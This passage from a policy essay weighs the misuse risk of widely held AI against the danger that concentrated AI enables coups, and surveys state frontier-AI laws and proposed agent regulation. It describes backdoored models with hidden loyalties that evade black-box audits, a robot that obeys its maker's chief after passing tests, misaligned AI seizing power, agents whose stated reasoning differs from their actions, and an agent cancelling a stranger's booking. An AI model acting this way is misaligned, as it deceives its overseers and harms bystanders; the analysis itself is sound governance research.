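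The risk per holder probably differs too. A large developer may have a more powerful model and attract more skilled thieves. But five developers would each need a yearly risk of about 9.5% to be as dangerous together as 500 holders at 0.1%. Unequal risk also affects whom a regulator should exclude. If 499 careful holders each had a yearly risk of 0.01% and one reckless holder had a risk of 5%, their combined risk would be 9.6%. Excluding the reckless holder would cut it to 4.9%, while excluding 494 of the careful ones would cut it to about 5%. A regulator that could identify the worst holder and deny it a licence would therefore reduce the risk about as much as one that excluded nearly everybody else.

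If a catastrophe at one of five giants would do a hundred times as much damage as one at any of 500 small holders, the expected yearly harm is the same for both groups. By this calculation, having a few holders is clearly safer only when a small holder could do about as much damage as a giant. Smith and Bostrom fear this most in the case of engineered viruses, which spread by themselves after a single release.

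The number of actors who hold a capability affects the risk of harm even if none of them is malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. In their model, each decision-maker estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. The most optimistic estimate therefore determines what happens to everyone, and that estimate tends to be higher in a larger group. If the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, one decision-maker wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does so is about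 50% with four decision-makers and 97% with twenty.

Some remedies for the unilateralist's curse don't change the number of holders. Decision-makers can hold a majority vote and respect the result, or each can require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In one version of the model, members of a group of four do best if they act only on estimates above 1. A regulator could also decide for the whole industry whether anyone may publish a certain kind of AI model, so that the most optimistic developer doesn't make that decision for everyone.

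Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support such conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, relies on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have suppressed dissent so heavily that some extra unilateral action helped. Ellsberg's leak is also a weak guide to decisions that could kill millions of people.

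### Keeping dangerous capability from terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that societies spread technologies that favour defence and limit those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. They put engineered viruses in the group to limit, because a virus can spread faster than researchers can develop a cure. They also include cyberattacks on power grids and waterworks, whose operators often cannot interrupt service to install security updates. Defenders do better with software that is updated often, such as the Chrome browser.

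Hendrycks and colleagues' plan copies the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced AI chips through sales licences, inspections and chips that report their location. Developers would protect their models' parameters against terrorists and disloyal employees, and an international agreement would forbid anyone to publish a model as capable as an expert virologist. Companies would also train models to refuse dangerous requests and check customers' identities, so that a verified virologist could get help that an anonymous user could not. Hendrycks and colleagues do not try to keep models from rival superpowers, because they think that would take years of extreme effort and drive out the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

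The nuclear precedent is encouraging. Bostrom notes that by 2019 only nine states had nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knew, no terrorist group had ever had one. But enriched uranium is still hard to make, whereas the cost of any given level of AI ability falls about tenfold each year, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's March 2026 essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. A capability that needs a warehouse of restricted chips today may soon run on a few ordinary ones. Chip controls would therefore delay its spread more than prevent it, although a delay helps if defenders use it to develop vaccines and repair old software.

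### Companies, a government or an international body

People who want few holders disagree about who the holders should be, and therefore about who would supervise them. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, relies on regulators and courts to control private companies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Aguirre wants nobody to build it until they can show that it is controllable, and would license weaker systems in tiers. Developers of the least capable systems would only have to notify the regulator, while developers of the most capable would have to give numerical guarantees of safety before starting work. Advanced chips could need regularly renewed permission to run, which the regulator could withhold to switch a model off. Strict liability would apply to systems that combine high capability,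 generality and autonomy.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing can keep up with safety practices, since the best ones may change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to identify them. They would presume developers partly responsible if somebody used their AI to cause serious harm, and leave developers to improve their own safeguards. Aguirre thinks liability alone cannot prevent large-scale disasters. His argument is stronger for the very worst cases, because no company could pay the damages for a pandemic that kills millions.

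Others would give the task to a government. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* argues that a company answers to its customers and investors, while a democratic state answers to all its people. It also doubts that competition would restrain the companies for long, because AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into an unbeatable one. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he has long thought a government project might be the better way to build AGI. Voters, legislators and judges would then supervise the project, but they would need control over it before it succeeded. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide for itself whether to share power.

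Rival states might also intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project because China could see it by satellite and would probably sabotage it rather than accept permanent inferiority. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* also concludes that merging Western efforts into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though the paper calls this judgement very uncertain.

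A third proposal is an international consortium, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Its members would watch one another and have less reason to race. But if every important decision required unanimity, the unilateralist's curse would work in reverse, and the most pessimistic member could block a good decision. Bostrom and colleagues cite the vetoes of the UN Security Council's five permanent members as an example. Ordinary citizens would also have less influence over such a body than over their own government.

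### Whether AI is more like industry than a bomb

Patel rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He argues that AI is more like industrialisation because it has thousands of uses throughout the economy, whereas a bomb has only one. Industry also led to chemical weapons, aerial bombing and the atomic bomb, but free societies banned or regulated particular weapons and uses rather than letting governments take over every factory. Patel would treat AI the same way, banning acts such as cyber attacks that are already unacceptable when a person commits them. He accepts that private companies are poor guardians of such a powerful technology, but sees no reason to think the Pentagon or the White House would be better.

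Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2025 that comparing AI with a general technology such as electricity plays down the danger to national security. They prefer to compare it with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which have peaceful uses, such as nuclear power, but can also cause mass destruction. Besides banning the use of industrial weapons, governments restricted trade in fissile material, chemical precursors and dangerous pathogens. They had good reason to, because a ban on use depends on deterring offenders or catching them in time, and Bostrom's apocalyptic residual cannot be deterred. Building a chemical weapon or a bomber also usually took a factory and many workers, any of whom might have talked, whereas Eric works alone.

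This argument justifies controls on far fewer agents than Smith's essay implies. Smith concedes that the public is allowed to own cars, although a driver can kill a crowd, because controlling cars like guns would devastate the economy. He also concedes that keeping agents from ordinary people would sacrifice similar gains. A government could reserve help with designing viruses for verified laboratories and leave everyday uses open to everyone. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary work, because the same agent can find security flaws for attackers and for the people who have to fix them.

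## The case that concentration is the greater danger

Hacking is hard to separate from ordinary work, and the problem extends beyond hacking because people can use almost any general-purpose tool to do harm. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research group fast.ai, based his case against concentration on this problem in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences for their developers. He thought such rules could make society less safe by creating a severe imbalance of power.

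### Howard's argument

Howard compares AI models to pens and computers, whose makers cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse them. If a law demanded that guarantee from AI developers, they could offer the public only a controlled service, not the full model, as OpenAI did when it let people use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. A developer's own staff could still retrain the model for new tasks, study how it works and use it to build a better one. Howard expects their advantage to grow, because better AI speeds up AI research and a popular service collects more data.

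Everyone who wanted money or power would then want full access. A large company or a government could train its own model, which Howard estimated would cost about $100 million. Others could steal one through bribery or blackmail, since a model is only a file of numbers. Ambitious people would also seek jobs at the companies that owned the models, or at the licensing agency, which Howard thinks might become the most powerful body in the world. He accepts that this matters only if AI becomes extremely powerful. Otherwise, licensing would at worst be unnecessary and cause some regulatory capture.

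Howard is right that developers cannot guarantee safe use. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that an open-weight model had cheaply turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. But a regulator doesn't have to demand a guarantee. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers under which developers could publish models they had shown to be safe enough and would withhold those that posed a credible threat of misuse. That would leave some capable models open, although the conditions for a safe release are often unclear.

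The services have also become broader than Howard expected. In 2023 he described ChatGPT as a small window into the full model. Andrew's agent used a closed model too, and it could make bookings and cancel a stranger's booking. Customers of such services still can't inspect the model or alter it freely.

The evidence for a growing advantage is mixed. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, and found that the gap was smallest around January 2025. The lead may therefore have grown, but not by much.

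These figures compare only released models, so they miss anything better that companies use internally. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies one technical area where closed developers could pull ahead, perhaps by training continuously on user feedback, which resembles the feedback loop Howard described. More importantly, Howard predicted what would happen under strict licensing, and open-weight models have kept up without such licensing. A law against publishing these models would remove the competition that makes the gap look small.

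Howard's figure of $100 million for training a frontier model is now far too low. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost in the billions. Howard pointed out that even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest companies had $7 billion in annual revenue, so it could afford $100 million. A $2 billion model would take more than a quarter of that revenue. When fewer organisations can afford to train a frontier model, theft and political pressure become more attractive. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use is an early example of such pressure.

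Howard's claims that models will leak and that control will leave power with a few are in some tension. If a stolen model were posted online for anyone to download, access would not stay concentrated for long. Howard's answer is that criminals, governments and large companies would have the full model, while law-abiding people made do with the service. In that case, the rules would concentrate permission to use the full model much more than access to it.

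Howard also thought regulation could wait, citing a forecast that gave transformative AGI less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. Agents have progressed enough since then to make that forecast look much too confident.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Howard says little about how the owner of a better model would take over a country. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power should explain how that power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought gave one such explanation in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

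People who seize power normally need soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the country running, and a coup fails if enough of these people refuse. Davidson and colleagues expect sufficiently advanced AI to remove this obstacle. If a president replaced soldiers with autonomous weapons, and officials with agents loyal only to the president, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. A very small group could then stage a coup, even in an established democracy. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* describes the same danger and adds that a state might raise its revenue from data centres instead of from people's work. A state funded this way would not depend on its citizens' labour or consent.

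The leaders of an AI company could also give their models a hidden loyalty. For example, a military robot might pass every security test and then obey the company's chief executive once the army had deployed it. If AI systems helped to train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models built with such loyalties. Outside testing mostly failed to detect them, but checks of the training data worked reliably. Outsiders need access to the data to make those checks, and a company's leaders could refuse it. The law may not deter them either. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), no court has tested whether the main American computer-crime statute covers employees who subvert a model they are authorised to work on.

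A few insiders might also have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. They could use it to gain influence until they were strong enough to take over. Rules that restrict access could directly increase this danger. A developer that shares its best model with only one ministry gives itself and the ministry a large advantage over everyone else, most of which would disappear if it sold the model to everyone.

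A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* thinks a coup attempt using AI would also make it easier for misaligned AI to take power, because the plotters would have to trust AI systems with the use of force and would have few people to control those systems. Misaligned AI has goals its makers did not intend.

Governments have long divided armed force among rival organisations to make coups harder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies this idea to computing and concludes that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Five ministries that bought agents from five companies would gain little protection if all the companies rented computers from one cloud provider. Democracies now decline more often through elected leaders gradually extending their own powers than through coups, and digital surveillance already helps these leaders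 suppress opponents.

### One Western project or several

A single Western AGI project would be an extreme case of concentration. Forethought argues against one overall but sees several points in its favour. Western companies would stop racing one another. Pooling their computing power might extend the American lead over China, which would give them time to slow down when the most dangerous systems arrived. One project would also have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and government help against foreign spies.

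Some of these advantages might not materialise. China might merge its own projects in response and try harder to steal the American model. A large enough project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Competition can also improve safety, for example when companies publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on power is clearer. With no Western competitors, fewer independent experts could expose a hidden loyalty, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models. It would also work more closely with the American government, so the two would be less able to restrain each other. A law could require the project to share its models and stay out of politics, but Forethought has not seen a plan that would clearly hold once the project had enormous power. The project would not have to sell good products to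 survive, as companies in a competitive market do, so it would share its models only as long as the policy lasted.

Forethought's verdict depends partly on its estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thought the risk was much higher might accept a greater danger of dictatorship in return for less racing. Forethought also acknowledges that its verdict would be wrong if the government could secure one project but not several, or if China lacked the chips to speed up. It thinks that having a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central body could train and test a model but be required to share it with private companies, which would adapt and sell it.

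### Restrictions that may not last

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments can restrict capable AI to a few actors. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they criticise nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build models or banning open weights. The methods for building capable models are already widely known and costs keep falling, so a government would need increasingly intrusive controls to stop them from spreading.

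A society that relied on these controls would be badly prepared if they failed. A single theft, or a cheaper way to train models, could suddenly give thousands of people a capability that nobody had planned for. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that if there were fewer models, more businesses would share the same flaws. They would rather make society resilient, so that it can limit and recover from harm whoever the attacker is. Governments could, for instance, help hospitals and schools find and fix weaknesses in their software.

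Their main example is software security. For years, automated tools have found certain flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted the tools and often got more from them than attackers did, because defenders had full access to their own systems. Earlier changes in computer security were more painful. In a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites. They accept that restricting access to advanced AI may help in the short run, but think it gains a few months at most.

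A few months can still be valuable. The attacks on Firefox exploited fixes that its developers had published but not yet delivered, so users needed protection only until the update arrived. Faster updates would also have protected them, and would work against attackers who already had a capable model. Biology is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They argue that terrorists still need materials and laboratory skills, whatever they learn from an AI model, and that governments can make these harder to get, for example by screening DNA orders. Such measures work only if governments introduce them in time.

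Governments may also fail to use the time that restriction gives them. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), a response to the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, warns that efforts to keep such models from bad actors may take money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. Kapoor and Narayanan understand why governments are tempted to restrict access, since a president can impose restrictions on a few companies, whereas resilience requires laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies. But this is also a problem for their own proposal, because wide access will leave hospitals and power grids exposed if governments are too slow to build resilience.

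Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that open release could make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, harder to control. They therefore recommend that governments encourage open models cautiously and prepare to change course, though a change would affect only models not yet released.

### What unequal access to agents does

Concentration could do harm even if everyone obeyed the law. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) distinguishes between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many. Earlier tools mostly helped people do their own work, but the owner of many agents can delegate whole projects to them. Agents may also compete directly, and studies cited in the paper found that a sophisticated agent could consistently get better deals when negotiating with a weaker one. In politics, a property company might have thousands of agents submit different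 comments to a public consultation, while residents opposed to the company had one agent to read and answer them.

Agents could also reduce inequality. A cheap agent could fill in benefit forms or compare prices for people who cannot afford professional help, and Sharp and colleagues suggest that governments might guarantee everyone a basic agent. Open-weight models would not be enough, because people also need computers and expertise to run them. Someone with a laptop can download the same model as the owner of a data centre, but cannot run thousands of copies of it. Removing restrictions on access would therefore leave much of the inequality in place.

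### Weighing misuse against a seizure of power

With the illustrative risk of 0.1% per holder each year, going from 500 holders to 5 cuts the yearly chance of catastrophic misuse by about 39 percentage points. Suppose that a seizure of power would do ten times as much harm as such a catastrophe. Concentration is then worthwhile only if it raises the yearly chance of a seizure by less than a tenth of that reduction, or about 3.9 percentage points.

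The threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Yearly risk of misuse per holder | Harm of a seizure relative to catastrophic misuse | Largest worthwhile rise in the yearly chance of a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 times | 3.9 points |
| 0.1% | 100 times | 0.39 points |
| 0.001% | 10 times | 0.05 points |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, such as the accident data car insurers use, or an exact model, such as the rules of poker provide. Neither exists for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Past coups are a poor guide to p because they depended on human soldiers. The harm of a seizure is also hard to estimate, because a dictatorship might last ten years or several centuries, and people disagree about the moral question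 of how to compare lost freedom with lost lives.

### Whether wide access would prevent a seizure

Supporters of concentration can reply that wide access also helps people who want to seize power. If so, p could be small or even negative. A forum post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don't Include Open Source AI*, asks what actors with armies, skilled hackers and large computers could do with open models only a year behind the frontier.

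This reply is strong when a ruler wants to replace soldiers and officials with AI. A ruler who uses a closed model depends on its developer, who may refuse to cooperate, as Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's requests. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. Citizens would have the same model, but the ruler would have the weapons and could run many more copies.

The reply works less well for hidden loyalties. A plotter could retrain an open model to serve the plotter, but independent researchers could also examine the published version, which they cannot do with a closed model. The reply fails for exclusive access, because a capability that everyone has gives nobody an advantage. Even then, insiders at a leading company would be some months ahead of the public, which could be a long time if AI were rapidly improving itself. The lag also limits what outsiders could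 do. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes the threat of a takeover by open-weight AI as limited, even if the big companies had their own AI under control.

Wide access therefore protects most against a plot inside an AI company and least against a government that already commands an army. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that developers share their most capable systems with several institutions. These measures would need more than one holder, but far fewer than 500.

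## The case for rules that restrain agents without concentrating them

Preventing misuse conflicts with preventing a seizure of power only if rules that restrain agents also mean that fewer people have them. Some lawyers and AI researchers think this depends on how a government designs the rules: which companies and acts they cover, and who pays for them. The idea is old. William Marcy's counter-offer to the 1856 ban on privateers would have applied to every armed ship, including naval ships.

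### Duties that begin at a certain size

Three American states have placed duties on the largest AI developers and mostly exempted smaller ones. California's SB 53 came first. Its text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds.

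A large frontier developer in California must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly tell the state about risks from the models it uses internally. A frontier developer with less revenue need only publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that has never trained a model above the computing threshold has none of these duties, even if it runs thousands of agents on another developer's model.

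| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended in 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |

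New York softened the RAISE Act before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes followed pressure from the technology industry, as Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The bill she signed defined large developers by computing power. The 2026 amendment defined them by revenue instead, as California does, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The new maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, so the amendment helped large developers as well as small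 ones.

The revenue test will matter more as computing gets cheaper. Only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Revenue is an odd measure of danger, though, because a start-up that had raised $5 billion and trained a frontier model would count as small if it had sold nothing. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

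New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The developer doesn't have to prove that the model is safe, as a licensing system might require. New York divides the cost of running its new AI office among large developers, so small ones pay nothing.

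All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes cyber attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but minor harms such as a cancelled gym booking fall far below the threshold. The laws do little to concentrate capability, partly because they restrict so little and still let anyone own, use or deploy an agent.

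### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. Such models improve when they use more computing power on each question, which a measure of training compute doesn't count. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the limit.

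Some dangers come from within a developer's organization rather than from its model. The developer might fail to protect a research secret from foreign spies, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug usually doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory. American regulators therefore approve drugs one by one but supervise many banks as institutions.

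Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much this year. It would cover the start-up with $5 billion and no sales if the start-up spent enough on that research and development. They expect the high threshold to spare small companies and reduce regulatory pressure towards concentration. A developer might split itself into several companies to stay below the threshold, but courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious.

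The threshold determines which companies have duties, but not what those duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from public disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licences of the nuclear industry, but don't choose one. Under nuclear-style rules, a company spending $900 million might decide not to grow, which would protect companies already above the threshold from a new competitor.

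A more serious problem is that size thresholds miss small but dangerous actors. In the earlier example, 499 careful holders and one reckless one had a combined yearly risk of 9.6%. If the five largest holders were all careful, a rule that made them perfectly safe would leave the combined risk at 9.6%. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, and say they have no very good answer. Strict limits on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. California's legislature also acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

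### Licences for high-stakes acts

A rule could instead apply to particular acts, whatever the size of the company behind the agent. Bovell's *Should AI Agents Require a License?* proposes licences only for agents that spend money, sign contracts or move financial assets. An agent that fills in forms or reviews job applications would not need one. The licensing body would work like Visa, the payment card network. It would check the identity of the person or company behind each agent, trace the agent's actions to them and revoke the licence if they committed fraud. An airline would have to check an agent's licence before selling it a ticket.

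This gives officials a checkpoint, much like the port where a privateer had to bring its prizes. Even an agent built on an open-weight model has to deal with a bank or a shop to spend money, and either can refuse it. Hacking has no such checkpoint, because an attacker's agent enters a server without permission. The list of licensed acts also has to be right. Andrew's agent moved no money when it cancelled the stranger's booking, so Bovell's system would probably not have required a licence.

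*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a broader version in which agents trade with one another in a controlled market, separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Each agent's registered role, such as data analyst, would determine which tools and data it could use. Only certified agents could request actions in high-stakes areas, and a person would check an agent's output before it affected the outside world. The researchers admit that agents might produce more requests than people could check.

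Every agent in this market, including any created by other agents, would have a digital identity that nobody could forge, linked to its legal owner. A tamper-proof log would record its decisions and transactions. The law professor Noam Kolt also recommends identifiers and logs. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) points out that software can record its activities in more detail than a human agent normally would, although an agent's account of its reasoning may not match what it actually did. Kolt also cites a proposal for real-time surveillance of agents. That would help investigators, but it could also show whoever ran the system what millions of people were buying, reading and planning.

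Rules on use can cover far more people than rules on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that an employer might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They imagine a small business, but they also say the bill exempted small businesses that used AI, so the example fits a larger employer better. Rules that covered only a short list of acts, such as making payments and controlling a power station, would avoid much of this burden. They would not deal with a model's hidden loyalty or tendency to deceive, because those can arise in training and users usually cannot detect them.

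Liability rules can also have unexpected effects on who builds agents. Under the law for human agents, the less control people have over an agent, the less likely they are to be liable for what the agent does. Kolt warns that applying this rule to AI would reward operators for not controlling their agents. He would ask instead who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it. He also considers a higher standard of care for specialised agents, such as those that give medical advice. OpenAI and Google might then stop making them and leave the work to poorer companies with less reliable agents, which would spread capability but make it less safe.

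### Whose interests an agent serves

Kolt argues for "inclusivity", meaning that an agent should take account of a wider range of interests than its user's, not that more people should have access to agents. An agent that pursues only its owner's profits might charge customers unfair prices or buy from suppliers that badly damage the environment. It would also be useful to criminals. Kolt draws on the law of trusts, under which a trustee may have to deal impartially with several beneficiaries. An agent built on this principle would have considered the stranger at the top of the gym's waiting list as well as Andrew.

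If agents reliably respected other people's interests, governments would have less reason to limit who could have an agent. But somebody has to decide which interests count. Kolt doesn't settle this, including whether developers may expect agents to serve their commercial interests. If a few developers decided, they would influence how everyone's agents behaved, and wide access would make this concentration of power harder to see.

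User-controlled agents are an alternative to agents run by platforms. The user chooses the model, sets the agent's permissions and keeps its records. This control matters most when the user's interests conflict with the platform's. Kolt describes a customer whose agent negotiates a price with the seller's agent, where one company built and operates both agents. A customer with an independent agent would have less reason to fear that the company favoured the seller. Open standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting AI systems to data, could also make it easier to change models without rebuilding the agent.

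Most users would still depend on someone else. Andrew ran the agent software himself, but Anthropic supplied the model and could have refused to serve him. An open-weight model would have ended that dependence, and no developer could have switched the agent off. A user with that much control can delete the logs and ignore safety updates, and may lack the money to pay a court judgment. Bovell's licence would restore some accountability for payments without returning control of the agent to a platform.

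### Sharing the cost of safety

Safety tests, records and audits can cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one, so one answer is to share them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest common safety standards, a central record of incidents and weaknesses, and a standard log format so that the same software could investigate a failure in any company's agent. They also suggest lighter disclosure duties for small firms. They worry that careful agents would be slower and more expensive than careless ones, and that the firms selling them would lose customers. Safety certificates might let careful firms charge more, but only if customers trusted the certificates.

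Firms could also share the cost of accidents. Before a high-stakes task, an agent would deposit a bond, much as a privateer's owners did. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the victim or to an insurance pool. The pool could also compensate people when many agents had contributed to the harm and nobody could tell which was responsible. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents and refuse those without adequate controls. But a thousand small firms may all use the same model, so one flaw could produce claims against all of them at once and empty the pool.

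Private auditors could do some of a regulator's work. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private bodies that compete to check companies against public safety goals. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, Ramakrishnan's co-author, proposes a voluntary version in which several private bodies under government supervision would certify developers. Companies that stayed out would remain under ordinary liability law.

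Ball prefers this to relying on the courts because injured people tend to sue whoever has the most money. He imagines a failing business that tells its AI sales agents to be more aggressive, and one then defames a competitor. The business, the start-up that built the agent and the developer of the underlying model could all be liable, but the developer would be the most tempting target. He also thinks competing certifiers would be more flexible than a central regulator and harder for special interests to capture. However, they might compete for customers by being lenient.

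Illinois has tried to limit that danger with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars audit fees that depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The developer must then publish the audit report, with permitted redactions. But the developer still chooses its own auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year has some reason to be lenient.

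There may not be enough competent auditors yet. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 delayed compulsory audits until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law left the audits out. In May 2026 a New York senator introduced a bill to require outside verification there. Illinois requires only large developers to hire auditors, so small firms avoid the cost, but their customers have no equivalent report on their agents.

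### Duties to serve everyone

Some lawyers would let a few companies provide the most capable AI but limit what those companies can do with their position. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) describes how American law has treated businesses such as railways, electricity companies, banks and grain elevators. Many other activities depend on their services, and competition often restrains them poorly, because one or a few firms can serve the whole market efficiently or because customers find it hard to switch. The law therefore aims to guarantee wide access, reliable service and equal treatment for customers in similar positions. Sitaraman thinks lawmakers must decide which layers of the AI industry to regulate, such as chips, cloud computing or models, and which duties suit each.

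A duty to serve would stop a model developer from refusing a customer because their products compete, and a duty not to discriminate would stop it from charging that customer more than others in the same position. Together, these duties would make it harder to sell the best model only to one ministry, which is one of the routes to a coup that Davidson and colleagues fear. They would do less about a model that the developer kept for internal use.

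A duty to serve everyone is compatible with keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals, because it requires equal treatment only for people in similar positions. A verified virologist is not in the same position as Eric, the teenager in Noah Smith's essay. The regulator would have to define narrowly which differences count, or a developer could call any unwelcome customer a security risk.

Utility law can also protect the companies it regulates. One of its traditional aims is to prevent "destructive competition", which may mean keeping new companies out. Sitaraman acknowledges that some critics see the whole field as a product of regulatory capture because businesses can benefit from it. He replies that the law serves several goals, and that reliable service at a fair price also helps the businesses that depend on it. A utility model for AI would probably suit cloud computing better than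 agent software, because new cloud companies need enormous amounts of money, while a small team can write an agent.

### Limits on how much power one owner can gather

Tomašev and colleagues would limit concentration directly. They think AGI may first emerge from many specialised agents working together rather than from one model. For example, one agent could find a company's accounts, another could extract the figures and a third could analyse them, while a fourth coordinated the work and wrote a report that none could have produced alone. Somebody who controlled enough agents could become very powerful without owning a frontier model, and we would not detect this by counting frontier developers.

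They propose that no agent, owner or group of agents should gather an outsized share of power and computing resources within the market. Monitors would watch for warning signs, such as an agent creating new agents unusually fast or using too much computing power. The monitors could then inspect that agent, restrict its resources or isolate it from the others. Taxes could discourage excessive accumulation. Every agent's identity would be traceable to its legal owner, so a company could not escape the limit by dividing its work among ten thousand agents.

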